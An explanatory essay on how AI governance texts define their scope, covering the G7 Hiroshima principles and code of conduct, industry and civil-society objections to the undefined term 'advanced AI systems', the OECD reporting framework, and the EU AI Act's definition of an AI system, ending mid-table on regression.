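# What counts as advanced AI: the scope of governance principles and the duties that follow

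## What does it mean to define the scope of AI principles?

The scope of a rule is the things and people it covers. Scope became a more pressing question for artificial intelligence in 2023, when governments began to write principles, codes and laws specifically for "advanced" or "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Any such document needs a scope definition, a passage that states which systems, models or organisations it covers. Some documents define their scope precisely, using a number, while others use only a phrase.

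A company that sells office software might add a button to its word processor that turns a few notes into a finished letter, using an AI model that another firm trained and that the company pays to access. Suppose a customer, a city council, then asks whether the company follows a certain code of conduct for "advanced AI systems". The company's legal department has to answer yes or no, but the code doesn't define the phrase. The letter-writing feature is plainly AI, and the model may be among the best in the world. But the product is a word processor, and much of the code concerns matters such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which the company has neither the staff nor the access to do.

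If a company's AI system falls within a document's scope, the company's commitments depend on the kind of document. Voluntary principles state aims, and nobody enforces them. A code of conduct lists more specific actions, which an organisation commits to by signing or by announcing that it follows the code. A law binds everyone within its scope and usually carries penalties.

In practice the three overlap. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company may rely on it to show that it complies with the EU AI Act of 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites practitioners who expect voluntary commitments to become market expectations that work much like regulation. California's Senate Bill 53, its September 2025 law on frontier models, made voluntary safety reporting compulsory. In the act's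 opening findings, legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but judged the reporting too uneven to protect the public (full text archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Loose wording in a non-binding text can end up in a binding one, as happened with the definition of "AI system". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) traced most regulatory definitions back to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which wrote its definition for non-binding principles and deliberately left liability aside. The EU then used a closely related definition in a law that has to allocate legal duties.

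Schwab and colleagues examined 101 documents relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, none of them home to a frontier developer, and found that 58 percent never define the class of AI in question. The share was higher among binding laws, at fifteen out of twenty. Not all of these omissions are faults. A law against faked sexual images, for example, can describe the harm without defining the model that made them. But an omission causes problems when a duty applies only to a class that nobody has defined. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on American law, describes the consequences: some companies comply with rules that were never meant for them, others unknowingly fail to comply and face punishment, and the public suffers through litigation and weaker protection.

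### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Who has to do what under AI rules depends on the difference between a "model" and a "system", though the two words mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. Sun and colleagues propose a working test for today's AI. The model is the set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture that arranges them. The system is one or more models plus an interface for input and output, and whatever connects the parts. In the office program, the model runs on another firm's servers. The system also includes the button, the standing instructions that the company attaches to every request, and the library of letter templates that the feature consults. The European Commission draws a similar line in explaining how the Act treats AI agents. It counts an interface as a system component, so a model with an interface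 will usually be an AI system.

The office company makes a system but not a model. Whether a code for "advanced AI systems" applies to it depends on what the drafters meant by "system", and drafters are careless with that word. Of the 52 definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, half describe a model and only four describe a system in the EU's sense. Eight use the word "system" but list properties of a model. Courts have also had to consider the distinction. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added at the system level led the model to produce the obscene replies.

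Three terms for AI models recur in discussions of scope. A foundation model is one that a developer has trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The EU AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. Generality is separate from capability, so a small, old model can be general-purpose without being near the frontier.

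"Frontier" is the hardest of the three terms to define. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, found no agreed definition: some writers go by capability relative to the best existing models, some also consider how dangerous a model is, governments tend to use the amount of computing, and some critics dismiss the term as hype. Under the relative definition, a model stops being frontier once enough better ones appear. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request, listed OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken both. Under Senate Bill 53, by contrast, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it remains one regardless of its age. Some definitions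 also cover products built on the models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts agents and robots built on frontier models as frontier AI, which would bring in many companies that have never trained a model.

Companies are also named by their role. A developer trains a model or builds a system, a deployer puts it to use, and a modifier changes someone else's model by training it further. These roles multiplied with general-purpose AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts it with older, single-purpose AI, where the steps from gathering data to building the model were tightly integrated. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider", and calls a company that integrates a model into its own system, as the office company does, a "downstream provider". The city council that uses the program is a deployer, but a private person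 writing a letter at home has no role under the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company can also take over the role of provider, if it changes the intended purpose of someone else's system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

### Proxies and their errors

A law against dangerous driving works better with something a police officer can measure, usually speed. A speed limit is a proxy for the danger that lawmakers care about. It is over-inclusive because it also prohibits driving that endangers almost nobody, such as a careful driver going slightly over the limit on an empty, dry road. It is also under-inclusive, since a drunk driver may kill someone while obeying it. Countries keep speed limits anyway because drivers can read a speedometer and officers can check speed with radar, whereas people often dispute whether driving was "dangerous". Many countries also have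 a separate offence of dangerous driving for cases that a speed limit doesn't cover.

Many fields of law rely on thresholds, numbers above which a duty applies. Bommasani and colleagues give American examples: banks with $250 billion or more in assets come under heightened scrutiny, and children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead. A bank does not suddenly become riskier when it passes $250 billion. Because most risks rise gradually but a threshold applies at a single point, some error near the threshold is unavoidable.

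Proxies for danger are less direct in AI than in driving. The most common one is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Each step makes compute a less accurate measure of risk. People also adjust their behavior to whatever is measured. A developer might keep a training run just under the threshold, much as drivers slow down for a speed camera and speed up after it.

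California's legislators considered both kinds of error. They wanted to cover "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they conceded in the same list of findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that further legislation might then be necessary. They accepted that the law might cover too little in the future in order to avoid covering too much now. That choice is defensible, but it depends on somebody noticing if smaller companies' models begin to pose such risks.

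### Schuett's test for a legal definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019, later revised) gives the fullest answer to which errors a definition can tolerate and what else it should do. The paper separates four parts of a rule's scope: what it regulates, whom, where and from when. It deals with the first, and derives six criteria for a definition from European and American law. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because under the principle of proportionality EU action must not exceed what its aims require. It should not be under-inclusive, because that makes a rule ineffective. It should be precise and understandable, because people must be able to know their obligations; the US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law fails if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". It should also be practicable and flexible, as a matter of good drafting.

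Schuett then asked whether existing definitions of "AI" pass, and compared them with three narrower ways of setting scope: by technical approach (how a system is made), by application (what it is for) and by capability (what it can do). The verdicts, which Schuett calls subjective, were these:

| Criterion | What it requires | "AI" alone | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
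| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that need no regulation | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Not under-inclusive | Takes in the cases that need it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precise | Shows clearly whether a case falls inside | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Understandable | Lets non-experts apply it, at least in principle | Debatable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Practicable | Takes little effort to check, with information normally at hand | Debatable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
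| Flexible | Survives technical progress | Passes | Unknown | Debatable | Passes |

The case against using "AI" alone rests mainly on the first and third rows. The word covers both programs that play games and programs that diagnose eye disease, and no single set of duties suits both. Many definitions define AI by comparison with human intelligence, which is itself disputed. Some also exclude dangerous systems. If AI means a machine that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot recognise pedestrians does not qualify. Schuett concludes that lawmakers should start with the risk they want to reduce and define its causes, preferably several together. The paper's examples include a rule for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and built by supervised learning (training on labelled examples).

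Courts often interpret vague words in laws, but Schuett argues that "AI" is extremely vague and that leaving it to judges would only pass the problem on to them. Schuett acknowledges that lawyers from common-law countries may be more willing to trust judges with this work. Schuett also responds to the objection that the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act used a single definition of AI, calling that definition an "empty shell" because the scope depended mainly on two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses.

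The argument against the bare word "AI" is persuasive, but the remedy works less well for advanced AI. Defining scope by application does best in the table on over-inclusion, but a general-purpose model has no one application, and the same model may draft a council's letters and search for holes in a bank's security. Defining it by capability passes on precision because Schuett's examples are close to yes-or-no matters, such as whether a machine can physically move things. Schuett doubted that anyone could define the generality of an AI's intelligence without being highly vague. EU lawmakers had to try, and they wrote "significant generality". The phrase "advanced AI" in the office company's code adds an adjective with no scale to a word that already fails on precision. The G7 governments worded their 2023 principles for "the most advanced AI systems" in roughly the same way.

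### Four ways to draw the line

Drafters have used four main methods, alone or in combination: a written description of what is covered, a threshold of training compute, a test of what the model can do, and an entity-based trigger, meaning a fact about the company such as its revenue or research spending. Description is by far the most common. Of the seventeen jurisdictions in which Schwab and colleagues found any definition, fifteen rely on a written description, on the kind of content a model produces, or on both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a numerical trigger and let the authorities designate a model. Bommasani and colleagues add the number of users as a possible basis. This basis would matter a great deal to makers of office software, but in the EU Act it is only one of several factors that the authorities may weigh.

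The office company would need different facts under each method. A description would require a lawyer's reading of the text. A compute threshold would require a figure that the model's developer may never have published, and a capability test would require results that the company probably cannot produce itself. The company knows its own revenue, but that alone may not determine whether it is covered. Senate Bill 53 has a revenue threshold of $500 million a year that applies only to developers of frontier models, so a software firm with billions in sales that has trained no such model is not covered.

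## What did the G7 principles cover, and why did software makers object?

The G7 is a group of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the EU takes part in its meetings. At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, a round of talks about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. By the end of October the talks had produced two voluntary documents, eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct that spells out each principle as a more detailed action. Both documents concern "advanced AI systems", but neither defines "advanced".

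### The draft and the final text

On 13 October 2023, the European Commission opened a one-week consultation on the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, which offered guidance on "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI". The G7 leaders published the final version, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, on 30 October. It covers "the most advanced AI systems", and the governments gave as examples "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems".

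The draft wording almost automatically covers the letter-writing button in the office program, because the button is generative AI, which the governments gave as an example of an advanced system. It would also cover a small, cheap chatbot far behind the best. The final wording looks much narrower, since few products can be among "the most advanced", but the governments did not say whether "advanced" means capable, large, new or dangerous, or how highly a system must rank to qualify.

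The grammar is also ambiguous. "The most advanced" clearly applies to foundation models, but a reader could take "generative AI systems" as a separate item, which would make the scope as broad as the draft's. The governments shortened the phrase to "advanced AI systems" for the rest of the document, so the word "most" does not appear in the eleven principles themselves. The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued the same day, also omits the word and refers to advanced systems, "in particular, foundation models and generative AI".

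It is also unclear who should follow the principles. The title mentions only organisations that develop advanced AI, the first paragraph adds organisations that use it, and the second extends the principles to "all AI actors, when and as applicable", from design through to use. In December 2023 the G7 governments added the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which repeated the eleven principles for everyone, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and included a twelfth on responsible use and digital literacy. The governments acknowledged that only developers of advanced AI can carry out some elements, but did not say which ones.

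### What the eleven actions involve

How much the wording matters depends on the duties a company takes on if it decides it is covered. The eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* follow the order of the principles. The last column of the table is an assessment of where the office company would stand, given that it pays for access to a model on another firm's servers.

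| Action | What a company does under it | The office company's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests for risks and reduces them, before and after release | Can test its feature, but sees the model only from outside |
| 2 | Watches for flaws, incidents and misuse after release | Can do this for its own product |
| 3 | Publishes reports on abilities, limits and test results | Can describe the feature, but relies on the model's developer for the rest |
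| 4 | Shares information about risks and incidents | Can do this |
| 5 | Adopts and publishes risk-management and privacy policies | Can do this |
| 6 | Protects model weights, servers and data from theft and insiders | Holds no weights |
| 7 | Marks AI-generated content where that is feasible | Difficult, because its output is text |
| 8 | Carries out or funds safety research | Could fund it, but has little to study |
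| 9 | Gives priority to AI for climate, health and education | Little connection with its product |
| 10 | Helps to develop technical standards and uses them | Can use them |
| 11 | Manages training data and protects personal data and intellectual property | Has no training data, but handles customers' documents |

A wide reading of "advanced" is most burdensome under Action 1. Developers are supposed to test their systems at several points in the systems' life, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, or attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The G7 code lists seven areas of risk for these tests, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers are also supposed to keep records that let them trace datasets and design decisions.

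If "advanced" covers only the best few models, a small number of developers do this work, each on its own model, which it knows in detail. If the term covers every product with a generative feature, thousands of software companies would run weapons tests on the same few models. Most of them lack the staff and access for such tests, so they would only repeat the developers' work, less well. But the list also includes bias and privacy, which do suit the office company. It is the right one to check, for example, whether its feature writes colder letters to people with foreign names.

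Action 3 calls for a public report with every "significant" new release, another term the governments left undefined. A developer of large models might make a few such releases a year, while an office program may change every month. The reports should include the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming, most of which the office company would have to copy from its supplier. But the city council that buys the program would benefit from information that only the office company can provide, such as which documents the feature sends to outside servers and which letters people shouldn't rely on it to handle.

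By contrast, a wide reading changes little under Action 6. Its main demand is that companies keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) in a secure environment with limited access, and watch for employees who might steal them. A company without weights has only its servers and customers' data to protect, which it should already be doing.

A defender of the wide reading can reasonably answer the charge of excessive burden by pointing to the code's qualifications. Companies follow the actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", and many steps apply only "as appropriate". The office company could therefore treat itself as covered and answer the question about weapons with a short note explaining that it relies on its supplier's tests. But the company would have to decide for itself whether it is covered and how much it must do, and a customer or a court could later disagree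 on either point.

### The software associations' objections

Two US-based trade associations told the governments that the scope was unclear. The first, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), wrote to the US Departments of State and Commerce on 24 October 2023, while the principles were still a draft. In its *Feedback on the G7 International Draft Guiding Principles* (2023), SIIA pointed out that the governments had not defined "advanced AI systems" and had given only two examples, which suggested that the principles covered only those types of AI. However, the draft introduced the examples with "such as", which normally signals an incomplete list, so the principles could have covered other types too.

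SIIA proposed borrowing the scope of the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies that July, which applied to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It argued that this would leave out technology with a lower or different risk, make the scope clear to the public and keep international policies consistent. SIIA also wanted the governments to distinguish AI developers from deployers, because some obligations make sense for only one of the two groups.

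The final text moved somewhat closer to SIIA's position, although it does not show who prompted the changes. The governments narrowed "advanced" to "the most advanced". They also added "where technically feasible" to the principle on marking AI-generated content, after SIIA had objected that existing technology could not reliably identify AI-generated text. They dropped the word "audits" from the principle on training data. But they did not adopt the White House wording and kept "all AI actors".

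BSA | The Software Alliance, which represents companies that sell software mainly to other businesses, wrote on 9 November, ten days after the final text appeared. Its letter lists forty members, including Adobe, Atlassian, Dropbox, Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, Workday and Zoom. A few train large models of their own, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list. Most members therefore resembled the office company, and a narrow scope would mean less work for them. That interest is a reason to examine their proposals closely, but it doesn't make their complaint about the missing definition wrong.

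In its *Comments on the Group of Seven Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles* (2023), BSA asked for a definition limited to "the most capable models that pose a high risk of harm". It argued that this would spare AI in low-risk settings and direct resources to where they matter most. The proposal also replaces "systems" with "models", which would probably exclude a company that builds products on someone else's model.

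BSA's definition is also weak because it requires both high capability and high risk but defines neither. The risk condition is especially awkward because the first of the eleven principles is about finding out what the risks are. If developers have to test only the models they already know are dangerous, nobody is responsible for discovering that a new model is dangerous. A capability condition alone would avoid this problem, since a developer can measure what a model does without first knowing how much harm it might cause.

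The alliance's second request was for consistent wording. Principle 2 asks organisations to use "AI systems as intended" and to monitor them after deployment, but it omits the word "advanced", so read literally it covers even a spam filter. A lawyer would probably say that the title and opening paragraph limit the whole document, so the omission matters less than the missing definition. The governments have not changed the wording, which also appears in the code of conduct and in the copy of the principles attached to guidance that Canada produced for small businesses under its 2025 G7 presidency.

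BSA also wanted separate responsibilities for developers, such as a software company that makes a speech-recognition system, and deployers, such as a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. The developer knows what data it used for training and what the system's limitations are, but generally can't see how customers use the system. The deployer knows how its staff use it and what people complain about. BSA concluded that Principle 2, on problems after deployment, should apply to deployers, not developers.

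The general point is sound, because a duty achieves little if the company that bears it lacks the information to carry it out. The conclusion about Principle 2 goes too far. It fits software that customers install on their own machines, but many developers of large models run them on their own servers and handle every request, so they may see patterns of misuse that no single customer could. The split into two roles also fits the office company poorly, because it develops a system by BSA's definition but knows as little about the model's training data as the bank does.

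### Respondents who wanted more protection

Civil-society groups raised different concerns in the European Commission's consultation on the draft. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) was concerned that people harmed by AI systems would have no regulator or court to turn to, because the principles are not binding. *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation* (Shrishak, 2023) proposed two further principles. One would forbid organisations to develop or deploy advanced systems that violate human rights, help terrorists or pose substantial risks. The other would require them to withdraw a system from the market if they could not control its risks. ICCL also wanted companies to disclose near misses as well as serious incidents, and asked for national and international monitoring bodies.

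The draft's introduction already contained a version of the first proposal, and ICCL wanted to make it a principle. The governments left it in the introduction and weakened it. The G7 draft ruled out advanced systems that "violate human rights". The final text drops those words, and the sentence is now about developing or deploying systems in harmful ways, though it still mentions substantial risks to human rights. SIIA had asked for a change in this direction, arguing that AI is a tool and no developer can prevent every misuse.

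Connected by Data, a group that wants communities to have more say over how organisations use data, proposed adding a principle on involving affected communities in the oversight of AI. Its submission, Davies's *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, called for mandatory public disclosure of incidents and for AI interactions to be labelled by default. It also proposed that developers, distributors and deployers should have to show that users understand a system before any liability for misuse passes to users.

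Neither group asked the governments to define "advanced". This makes sense from their point of view, because a person who loses a job to a biased system is harmed whether the system is new or old, and a vague scope that might cover more companies does such people no harm. The vagueness was a problem for the software associations, while the civil-society groups were more troubled by the lack of enforcement. The complaint about enforcement has continued, and in June 2025 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, urged the G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law, according to its *Hiroshima AI Process*.

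### The case for an open definition

The governments left the definition open because they planned to keep discussing and elaborating the principles, which they called a "living document". They also said that different jurisdictions could implement the principles in different ways. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the G7 wording a "tentative definition" that probably reflects a wish to adapt to later advances. A numerical threshold set in October 2023 would soon have needed revision. Vagueness is also less dangerous in a voluntary text than in a criminal law, because a company that misjudges whether the text covers it does not face a fine.

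The same article gives the best reasons to doubt this defence. Habuka and Socol de la Osa explain that companies can cite a voluntary code in their contracts, and that courts may consider one when deciding who is liable for harm. Japan also built the principles into its April 2024 guidelines for business. The scope of a voluntary text can therefore matter to a company that never signed it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa conclude that the meaning of "advanced AI systems" remains unclear, and they propose a glossary or an agreed method of classification. They note that nobody has settled whether to classify systems by computing operations, by the size and quality of the dataset, or by the kinds of input and output they handle.

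An open definition is a good choice if somebody later makes it more specific. CAIDP's chronology, which runs to spring 2026, includes ministerial declarations, new membership groups and an action plan, but no revised version of the principles or the code. In practice, the meaning of "advanced" has come to depend on who takes part.

### Who has used the framework

In 2024 the G7 governments asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor how organisations apply the code. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer. They included start-ups, academic bodies and firms specialising in AI compliance and auditing, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the finished framework in February 2025. Organisations answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD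 publishes the answers.

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had the same questions for everyone. Several concerned "advanced AI systems", a term the framework did not define. Business at OECD, the association that represents business views at the OECD, described the framework as "aimed specifically at organizations developing the most advanced AI systems" in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* of 14 April 2025.

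Later that month the OECD published reports from a much more varied group. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists nineteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the telecoms companies KDDI, NTT, SoftBank and TELUS. It also lists Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea and a small German consultancy called Data Privacy and AI.

Fayston Preparatory School's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how broadly the term could be applied. Its single author describes a plan for governing AI in schools that no school had yet put into use. The author had trained no foundation models and collected no data under the plan, and the answers on red-teaming and security describe what a school would do in future. The plan may well be useful to other schools, but it has little to do with "the most advanced AI systems".

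TELUS Digital, an IT services company, filed a report in May 2025 even though it considered itself outside the scope. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Much of its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes ordinary software practice, such as unit tests, penetration tests, access controls and the separation of test systems from live ones.

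Bogen and colleagues studied the 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people in the field and interviewed some of those involved. Eighteen of the reports came from organisations with at least 250 employees and three from organisations with fewer than ten. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or did something else. Some specialised companies that might have benefited thought the framework was mainly for developers of foundation models. The researchers report that the OECD defines "advanced AI systems" for participants as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This is essentially the OECD's general definition of an AI system, so the word "advanced" doesn't narrow it and systems such as spam filters are included.

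*The HAIP reporting framework*, the OECD's account of feedback from participants, presents the broad definition as partly an advantage because it allowed a diverse group to take part, although some companies were unsure whether to write as developers or deployers. This is a fair argument, since the scheme is meant to spread good practice, and a school or phone company benefits from thinking through its risks whether or not its AI is advanced. But the broad definition also makes the reports hard to compare, and comparison was one of the framework's stated aims.

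The G7's own guidance has also moved towards the wide reading since the leaders wrote "the most advanced AI systems" in 2023. In July 2025, Canada held a workshop on how small businesses could apply the principles. The workshop and a follow-up survey together drew more than 260 participants from 26 countries. The Government of Canada's resulting *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* applies Principle 1 to AI tools that manage schedules or organise orders, and Principle 2 to customer-service chatbots. Participants found these two principles, along with the one on technical standards, the hardest to apply. The toolkit's modest advice is that a business should consider what could go wrong, buy from a supplier that has tested its product, and contact the developer if the chatbot keeps giving false answers.

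On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the framework, with a particular focus on small and medium-sized businesses. An organisation now states whether it is a model developer, an application developer, a deployer, or several of these. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* defines an application developer as one that builds AI models into applications or services and makes them available to others. The office company, which did not fit exactly into either of BSA's two roles, fits this definition exactly. Each question is marked with the roles it suits. The question on the sources of training data, for example, is marked only for model developers. In the cybersecurity questions, a company can also answer that it has delegated the responsibility by contract to its model or infrastructure provider.

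The new version thus addresses much of the software associations' second objection, about roles, but not the first, since the questionnaire still refers to "advanced AI systems" throughout without defining them. Separating the roles makes a broad reading less harmful, because an application developer can skip the question about training data. But the office company still cannot tell from the questionnaire whether its product is advanced.

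Participation has grown. More than fifty organisations had pledged to report under the new version by the time it launched, according to the OECD (2026). On 30 November 2026, the OECD's list of reports had 60 entries, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. More than half of the 2026 reports came from organisations that had not filed before, among them the Paris transport operator RATP, the freelance marketplace Malt and the advertising company Criteo. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had no entries the year before. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School reported again. About twenty of the organisations that pledged in May had filed a report in 2026. Mistral AI, the French model developer, had pledged but did not yet appear on the list.

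The process has wider support than the list of reports shows. CAIDP records that by March 2026 the group of governments backing it had 66 members, and a parallel community of partners had 38 organisations. BSA joined the partners in October 2025, two years after its letter.

A company's place on the OECD's list is weak evidence of how advanced or safe its AI is. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* bases eligibility on an organisation's location. OECD staff check that the organisation has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the answers, and a listing does not certify compliance with the code. If the office company filed a report, the city council could read how the company describes its own practices, which may be useful, but it would still not know whether the governments meant the code to apply to a word processor.

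## How do rules tell AI from ordinary software?

The office company's letter-writing feature can be advanced AI only if it is AI. Most recent laws define AI with some version of a sentence that the OECD wrote in 2019 and revised in November 2023. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. In the revision, the OECD dropped the reference to humans, made "infers" the main verb, and added "content" to the outputs, which brought in generative AI. EU lawmakers put nearly the same sentence into Article 3(1) of the AI Act, and Colorado's legislators copied most of it in 2024.

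### The seven elements of the definition

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act into seven elements, most of which ordinary software also has.

| Element | The Commission's reading | Does ordinary software have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software of any kind, even quantum or biological | Always |
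| Varying levels of autonomy | Produces output with some independence from people | Usually |
| May adapt after deployment | Optional, so a system that never changes can still be AI | Makes no difference |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has goals that a developer wrote in, or that its behaviour reveals | Usually |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Developers built it with AI techniques | Rarely |
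| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Covers almost any useful output | Often |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Affects objects, data or other software | Usually |

A program can count as autonomous even if a person types in all its input, as long as it then produces the output by itself. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) points out that this is merely automation, which classical software also achieves. The Commission adds the condition that no human has specified the output exactly, but autonomy then means much the same as inference.

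The remaining term, "infers", has several meanings. Statisticians use it for drawing conclusions about a population from a sample, and machine-learning engineers use it for running a finished model on new data. In the Act it refers mainly to how developers built the system. Recital 12, part of the explanatory introduction that guides how courts read the Act, describes a capability to derive models or algorithms from data. Two programs that behave identically can therefore differ in legal status if one developer wrote the rule by hand and the other had a computer work it out from examples.

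The recital names two families of techniques that enable inference, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". In the second, experts write down facts and rules and the program reasons from them. The recital excludes programs that only carry out rules "defined solely by natural persons".

The second family is hard to reconcile with that exclusion, since human experts write its rules too. The Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but elsewhere mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. It also lists search methods among AI techniques, yet excludes a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions with a formula.

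### What the Commission excludes, and why

The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025, when the definition took effect, and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the definition. Four kinds of program fall outside the definition.

Basic data processing is the easiest kind of software to tell from AI. It follows fixed instructions without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage. Examples include a database that finds everyone who bought a product last month and a dashboard that charts sales by region. Classical heuristic systems, such as some chess programs, apply rules of thumb that people wrote in advance.

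The Commission excludes simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's, from what counts as AI. It concedes that these systems may technically rely on machine learning, but leaves them out "due to [their] performance", because a basic statistical rule would do as well.

The remaining group is systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation. A weather service, for example, might use machine learning to approximate the physics of clouds and speed up its forecasts. The Commission excludes these systems on the grounds that the learning improves the computation and does not change how the system makes decisions. It also suggests that long-established use can indicate that a system does not go beyond basic data processing. In the same paragraph it mentions "linear or logistic regression methods", two of the most common techniques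 in statistics.

ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) criticised several of these reasons within days. Under recital 12, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing", so the Commission contradicted the recital when it wrote that the optimisation systems can infer but do not transcend basic data processing. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* makes the same criticism. ICCL also argued that a technique's age should be irrelevant.

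ICCL is right about age, since spam filters that learn from labelled emails have been common for more than twenty years and the Commission uses one as an example of AI. The performance test has a different flaw because, read literally, it would exempt a large neural network from the law if its developers trained it so badly that it predicted no better than an average. Schuett found the same mistake in definitions of AI that exclude a faulty self-driving car.

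*How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), a post on the technology-law blog Technology's Legal Edge, called the resulting classification arbitrary because a simple statistical model does not count as AI while a neural network doing nearly identical computations does. The Commission had a difficult job because Recital 12 required it to exclude "simpler traditional software", and no technical boundary separates simple software from the rest. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”*, suggested a presumption that, for now, only certain technologies such as machine learning count as AI. That would help with most office software, but not with regression, because people disagree about whether it is machine learning.

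### Four programs

A lender's spreadsheet might show "refuse" whenever an applicant earns less than a set amount. The formula runs by itself, has an objective and produces a decision that affects someone's life. Inference is the only part of the definition it doesn't meet, because a person chose the rule and the amount. The Commission excludes standard spreadsheet programs unless they contain AI features. Yet most spreadsheet programs can fit a straight line through last year's sales and extend it into next year, which is linear regression.

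A spam filter that learned from emails people had marked as spam is an AI system, even if it stopped learning before release, but one that only blocks a list of addresses is not. The difference has little practical effect, because the Act places no particular duties on makers of spam filters.

**A credit score.** Logistic regression estimates the probability that a borrower will default as

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

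Each x is a fact about the borrower, such as income or the number of late payments, and each w is a weight. People choose the form of the equation, and a computer sets the weights and the constant b to fit the records of past loans. The same equation describes a neural network with a single artificial neuron, so this is almost exactly the case the law blog described.

Whether regression counts as AI matters because the Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, the category with the heaviest duties for AI systems. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes that lenders and insurers often use regression for such work. If regression isn't AI, the Act doesn't cover many of the systems that legislators presumably had in mind.

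Poretschkin and Naeven tried to make the question more precise by grading programs on how much the data shape the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Their scale leaves out logic- and knowledge-based techniques.

| Level | What the data determine | Example | AI under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Plain logistic regression | Unclear |
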